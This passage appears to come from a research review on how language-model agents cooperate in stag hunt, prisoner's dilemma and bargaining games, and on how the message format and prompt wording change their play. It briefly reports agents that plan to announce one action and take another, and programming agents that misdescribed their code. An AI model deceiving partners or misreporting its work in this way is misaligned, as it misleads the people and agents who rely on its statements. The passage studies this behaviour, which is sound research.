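The link between reasoning and decision was less reliable. Wang asked Haiku to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed, the rule for choosing and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 42% when it needed 16.7%. By its own rule it should have raised, but it called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Haiku broke its rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but about one of these errors were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner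 made this kind of mistake much less often.

A similar lean towards caution would mislead an experimenter trying to diagnose a failure to cooperate in the stag hunt. Suppose an agent writes that its partner is 80% likely to hunt stag, correctly notes that hunting stag is better when that probability is above 67%, and then hunts hare to be safe. Its plan shows neither distrust nor a misread payoff, so an experimenter who took it at face value would suspect deliberate conflict. The experimenter could test this with an instruction like Wang's. If the agent hunts stag when told to apply its own calculation, it was probably already willing to cooperate.

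An agent's statement about its partner may also be inaccurate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what three open-weight models said about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, with what a simple statistical model predicted from their internal activity. The statistical model was more accurate in four of five comparisons. The language models weren't necessarily lying, because the statistical model was trained on the correct answers and could pick out information that a language model held but never used. Making the best use of that information would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. By contrast, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) suggests that models form beliefs as they reason and then use them to choose their actions.

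Sobotka and colleagues also found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced actions more than beliefs the models held only internally. In the repeated games, Shi and colleagues showed each agent its private plan again before it spoke and before it acted, so a plan to announce cheap and order expensive may have helped cause the broken announcement as well as predicting it. The prompt could also have encouraged such plans by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say.

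An experimenter can test for this by changing only the plan:

- Running the game without the planning stage would show whether agents break their word as often when nobody asks them to plan.
- Hiding the plan before the final choice would show whether agents reach the same decision without it.
- Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" in the plan, and leaving everything else alone, would show how far the action follows the written intention.

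If agents break as many announcements when they aren't asked to plan as when they are, the plan probably records a tendency they already had. If they break far fewer when they aren't asked, some of the deception that Shi and colleagues call premeditated came from asking them to plan.

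## Whether the message format changes how language-model agents play

A model may act differently when it is asked to write down a plan or when the kind of message it can send changes. Working agents normally communicate in open language, so menu results describe them only if they play much the same way with a menu. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 varied the messages while keeping the game the same, but none compared a menu of announced actions with open chat in one game. The evidence on how well menu results carry over is therefore indirect.

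### Open language, numbers and silence

Buscemi and colleagues compared open English messages with silence and with strings of ten numbers in 26,880 games. Each game paired two copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The pairs played the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and harmony. In snowdrift, each player would rather leave a shared job to the other, but both earn nothing if neither does it. In harmony, a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. For every combination of model, game and message format, they ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games with each mix of "cooperative" and "selfish" agents.

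The table shows the share of decisions that were cooperative in some of the single-round games.

| Model | Game and pair | Open language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stag hunt, one cooperative and one selfish agent | 35% | 52% in silence |
| Mistral Large | Stag hunt, one cooperative and one selfish agent | 27% | About 50% in the other formats |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Stag hunt, one cooperative and one selfish agent | 37% | 88% in the other formats |
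| GPT-4o | Prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents | 14% | 0% in silence |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents | 33% | 74% in the other formats |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents | 2% | 53% with decimal numbers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stag hunt, two selfish agents | 4% | 59% with decimal numbers |

A mixed pair scores 50% if the cooperative agent hunts stag and the selfish one hunts hare. GPT-4o's mixed pairs scored 52% in silence, so the agents were probably playing their assigned characters. With open language the score fell to 35%. If the selfish agents never hunted stag, the cooperative ones hunted it only about 70% of the time. Choosing hare may have been good play, since it is the better choice when a partner announces hare.

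But the same pairs also fell to 35% when they exchanged ten decimal numbers with no assigned meaning, so a clear statement of intent can't be the whole explanation. The prompts for the English messages and for these numbers both told each agent to identify with its assigned character and stay in it. When another prompt asked only for random numbers, without this instruction, GPT-4o's mixed pairs hunted stag about as often as in silence. Some of the apparent effect of communicating may therefore come from reminding the agents of their assigned characters.

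The reminder doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's results, because the model kept cooperating when it sent numbers under the same instruction. Its selfish pairs cooperated in 74% of prisoner's dilemma decisions in the formats without language, as if they had mostly ignored their assigned selfishness, but in only 33% when they had to write in character. Whether an experimenter would call this model cooperative therefore depends on the format. Chat gives the better diagnosis here, because agents instructed to be selfish are close to a case of deliberate conflict.

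The two models also moved in opposite directions over ten rounds. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated 53% of the time with language and 19% with numbers. DeepSeek-V3's selfish pairs cooperated 18% of the time with language and 96% with numbers. Under the published prompt for this game, only the final round's penalty counts, so an agent's choices in the first nine rounds were also a form of cheap talk.

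These comparisons come from a much larger set. The researchers highlighted 13 and corrected their significance tests for only those, so the smaller effects are less certain than they look, though a gap of 51 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In other cases the format made little difference. GPT-4o's play in single-round snowdrift hardly varied with the kind of message, and Mistral Large almost always did what its assigned character implied.

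The version of the study that Buscemi and colleagues released in January 2026 tested only GPT-4o, because early runs with Claude and Mistral models had produced unstable strategies. GPT-4o's results in the prisoner's dilemma did not generalise to DeepSeek-V3, since language helped selfish pairs of GPT-4o agents but hurt selfish pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents.

### Bargaining with and without words

The closest thing to a test of structured messages against chat is a bargaining study, Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Two copies of the same model act as a seller and a buyer who resells the goods. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to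 ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree.

When demand is high, the best quantity is 80 units, which gives the pair a joint profit of about 2,160. A payment of 3,480 would split this profit equally. The agents want different payments, but both prefer almost any reasonable deal to none, so a failed negotiation is a failure to cooperate.

Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could add written messages to their offers, and another 2,160 in which they could only make, accept or reject numerical offers. Nine models took part. The table shows the share of the best possible joint profit they achieved, counting a failed negotiation as zero. The middle figure in the last column is calculated from the other averages.

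| Models | Offers with messages | Numerical offers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | About 92.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| All nine | 95.4% | 92.8% |

Without messages, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the number of failed negotiations rose from 24 to about 78. These additional failures account for nearly all of the lost profit. Pairs that reached a deal earned an average of about 96% of the possible profit in both formats. Messages therefore helped some pairs reach a deal but did little to improve the deals themselves.

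The average division of the profit also barely changed, but some models shifted in opposite directions. Without words, GPT-5-mini's buyers took 51.3% of the profit instead of 41.9%, and GPT-4o-mini's buyers also gained. Sellers gained with Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro, and the other five models showed no detectable change. The same companies' models generally favoured buyers with or without language, so Liang and Xu conclude that these tendencies don't depend on persuasion alone. They contrast this with a competition of more than 180,000 open-ended negotiations between AI agents, in which warm language affected the outcome.

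A numerical offer becomes the contract if the other side accepts, so it is not cheap talk. Liang and Xu's result therefore shows what language adds to a structured exchange that already commits the speaker. Ben-Ner and colleagues also added chat to structured proposals, which players made by clicking, but those proposals bound nobody. With a menu of promises, an agent also has to decide whether to believe its partner, and words may matter more there.

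### One word or one sentence

Models can sometimes coordinate with very little language. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used the four-player stag hunt that *Byzantine Cheap Talk* later borrowed. Groups of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 had a cooperation rate of 0% in silence and 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast one word of its choice. In groups with two pairs from the same model families, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same pattern.

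Longer messages could have added at most about 3 points in the mixed groups, so a menu would probably have been enough for this game and these models.

However, the two conditions differed in more than the word. In the word condition, the prompt included an instruction to send a message "that will help you coordinate with others". The prompt for silent agents described the hare as the safe, low-risk outcome and did not mention coordination. The hint about coordination may account for some of the rise. An experimenter could test this by adding that sentence to the silent condition.

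Madmoun and Lahlou also added cheap talk to a ten-round public-goods game in which agents could pay to punish one another. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, so measuring only contributions would have made the messages look beneficial. If these percentages are shares of each agent's 20 tokens a round, then without punishment the agents would have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them. Punishment would therefore have cost each agent about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. The researchers explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

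Short messages did worse in a different setting. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) placed 50 copies of one model in a network, where each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Each round, an agent sent the same message to all its neighbours, either a sentence or a single word. The models tested were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, all small by current standards at 7 to 9 billion parameters.

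To measure how smoothly the share of cooperating agents changed from round to round, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the ten rounds and calculated how far the actual shares typically lay from it. They tested each of the four models on three kinds of network, giving 12 comparisons with silence for each message length.

| Message | Smoother than silence | Rougher than silence |
|---|---|---|
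| One sentence | 11 of 12 (4 significant) | 1 of 12 (none significant) |
| One word | 5 of 12 (2 significant) | 7 of 12 (3 significant) |

The only two significant improvements with one-word messages were in Falcon. Lorè and Heydari suggest that when agents can't say more than one word, silence may be better. The one-word limit made a negligible difference in two-agent games. Using one word well may be harder in a neighbourhood because the same word goes to several partners, each with its own record of cooperating or defecting. A menu entry sent to a whole group would have the same problem.

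The differences are small, though. The largest significant one moved the cooperation rate about 2.4 percentage points further from its curve. Qwen's change was larger, at 5.2 points, but not significant, which suggests that ten networks per model are too few for precise estimates. Smoothness also doesn't measure cooperation, since a group in which nobody ever cooperates has a perfectly smooth curve, so the result doesn't show that one-word messages made the agents less cooperative.

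### Content, or just text

Lorè and colleagues studied the same four models in pairs, with one-sentence messages. They ran 19,200 ten-round matches across four games and six ways of describing the situation. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Joint cooperation also rose with messages, by 26 to 30 points depending on the game.

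The drop in switching varied widely between models. It was 83.2 points in Qwen and 73.5 in Granite, but 14.5 in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon. Qwen and Granite could fall furthest because they had switched more than 90% of the time in silence. An agent that chose at random in each round, with fixed odds, would switch at most half the time. Qwen's play was more regular, with the action changing in every round in 91.5% of its silent records.

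The model switched actions 99.8% of the time even in harmony, where cooperating always gave a higher payoff. Neither distrust of the partner nor a wish to exploit it can explain that. The researchers suggest that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would fit the pattern, though they did not test this. Under the definitions used here, this is confusion. A message that ends the alternation also raises cooperation, so an experimenter who compared only silence with messages could conclude that the message reassured the agent about its partner when it had actually stopped the repetitive switching.

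The replayed decisions described earlier help separate these possibilities. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the partner's latest message, or the text that replaced it, reduced switching compared with no message. Negative numbers mean the text increased switching.

| Text in place of the message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
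| Unrelated text without a label | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The measured benefit of the real message depends on which filler serves as the baseline. The real message was clearly better than unlabelled text only in Qwen, but it was better than text with the same label in all four models, by 21 points in Qwen and 10 in Granite. However, a partner that replies with something irrelevant is strange, so the second comparison may measure the harm done by nonsense as much as the benefit of a sensible message. In Gemma and Granite, the real message did no better than no message.

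Granite's result also shows that replaying single decisions can miss some effects of messages. Messages cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games, yet its partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect. The reduction must have come from something the replay held fixed, such as earlier messages, the model's own statements or the more stable history that these produced.

The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. Models received a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. Compared with the mutual-benefit message, the self-interest message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch if the partner had just cooperated, and 24.3 points less likely if the partner had just defected. The same menu announcement may therefore work differently in the first round and the fifth, even though its wording is fixed.

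### The rest of the prompt

Changing the message format usually means changing the instructions too, and the instructions can matter more than the messages. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* gives the clearest example. In one set of conditions, with no dishonest agent in the group, the researchers varied which of the one-word messages each agent received and what the prompt said about who could see them. In the silent versions, the prompt mentioned neither who could see which messages nor how many players there were. Each figure is the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, over 20 games of five rounds.

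| Messages each agent received | Prompt explained who sees what | Prompt didn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except that the central agent received everyone's | 0% | 80% |

The figure was 77% with the standard prompt, which included everyone's messages but no extra explanation. Agents in each row of the table received the same kinds of message, so the gap between the columns comes from the wording. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* attributes it to agents reasoning about players they couldn't hear from. But the silent version removed two things at once, and the number of players may itself matter.

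An agent that knows it has three partners needs to think each will choose stag with a probability of at least about 0.67 for stag to be worthwhile. If it hears from two agents and assumes they are the whole group, 0.55 is enough, and if it hears from one, 0.30 is enough. On this account, the agents cooperated because they mistook the game for an easier one. This can't be the full explanation, because it also predicts that the agents who heard only from the centre would cooperate most readily, but their groups did slightly worse than the others.

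The standard prompt's 77% is also lower than Madmoun and Lahlou's 96.7%, although both studies used the same four models. One reason may be that the 77% counts only cases in which all four agents cooperated, while 89% of individual choices were cooperative. The later study also ran for five rounds instead of three and removed the randomness from the models' sampling. Cooperation fell from 98% in its first round to 85% in its last.

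The way a game is described can even reverse the effect of messages. Lorè and colleagues presented each game as a neutral, business, environmental, social, team or international problem. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and significantly increased it in five. All five increases occurred when Falcon or Gemma played under a social or team description. Lorè and Heydari found a similar reversal with sampling randomness turned off, so sampling noise was not the cause. In the socially framed prisoner's dilemma, Falcon's cooperation curve was perfectly smooth without messages and highly erratic with them.

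An experimenter who compares a menu with chat should hold the rest of the prompt constant. This is difficult because a menu has to list its messages, and a list that includes "I will hunt stag" may itself remind an agent that hunting stag is an option worth considering. One solution is to show the same list to agents in every condition. Silent agents would read it but be unable to send anything, and chatting agents would read it as a set of examples they could ignore. Any remaining difference between menu and chat would then come from what the agents could say.

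### From a menu to the chat that agents use

Menu results should carry over best to open chat when free messages resemble menu entries. GPT-4o's published messages in the prisoner's dilemma of Buscemi and colleagues resemble them to some extent. A cooperative agent proposed that both cooperate, because each would then receive a penalty of only 1. Its selfish partner proposed that both defect, citing self-preservation. Each then did what it had proposed. The agents could have communicated almost all of this using a menu that included messages giving reasons.

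Researchers picked these two messages as examples, though, so they can't show what models usually write, and the prompt had told the agents to stay in character and be convincing. The task matters too. The programming agents in *CooperBench* wrote long technical messages, ignored questions and misdescribed their code, none of which they could have done with a list of announcements.

An experimenter can measure how closely open chat resembles a menu of announced actions. Suppose agents write 200 messages in open chat before playing stag hunts, and readers try to replace each one with the closest menu entry. If 180 messages fit, the menu covers most of what these agents say, and the other 20 show which entries are missing. Even then, the original wording might affect how the agents play, for instance if a long promise sounds more sincere than a short one.

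The replay method can test whether the message format changes an agent's play. The experimenter takes a recorded game, replaces the chat message "Let's both go for stag, I'd only lose by ditching you" with "I will hunt stag", and recalculates the listener's next move. If the probability of hunting stag is 82% with the original and 80% with the menu entry, the extra words had little effect on that listener. If it falls to 50%, a menu result would poorly predict how the agent plays in conversation. This test is easy to run on several models. But Granite's messages worked over whole games and not in the replay, so the experimenter should also run some complete games in each format.

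The choice of model needs as much care as the choice of format. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and the models in the two studies of switching and smoothness were already small when the researchers chose them. In Liang and Xu's study, removing language lowered joint profit by 0.6 points for the three strongest models, about 4 points for the middle group and 3.3 for the weakest. More capable models may therefore depend less on the format to find a good joint outcome. But removing language still changed who benefited when Gemini-3-Pro played, so a strong model may reach a deal in both formats without reaching the same one.
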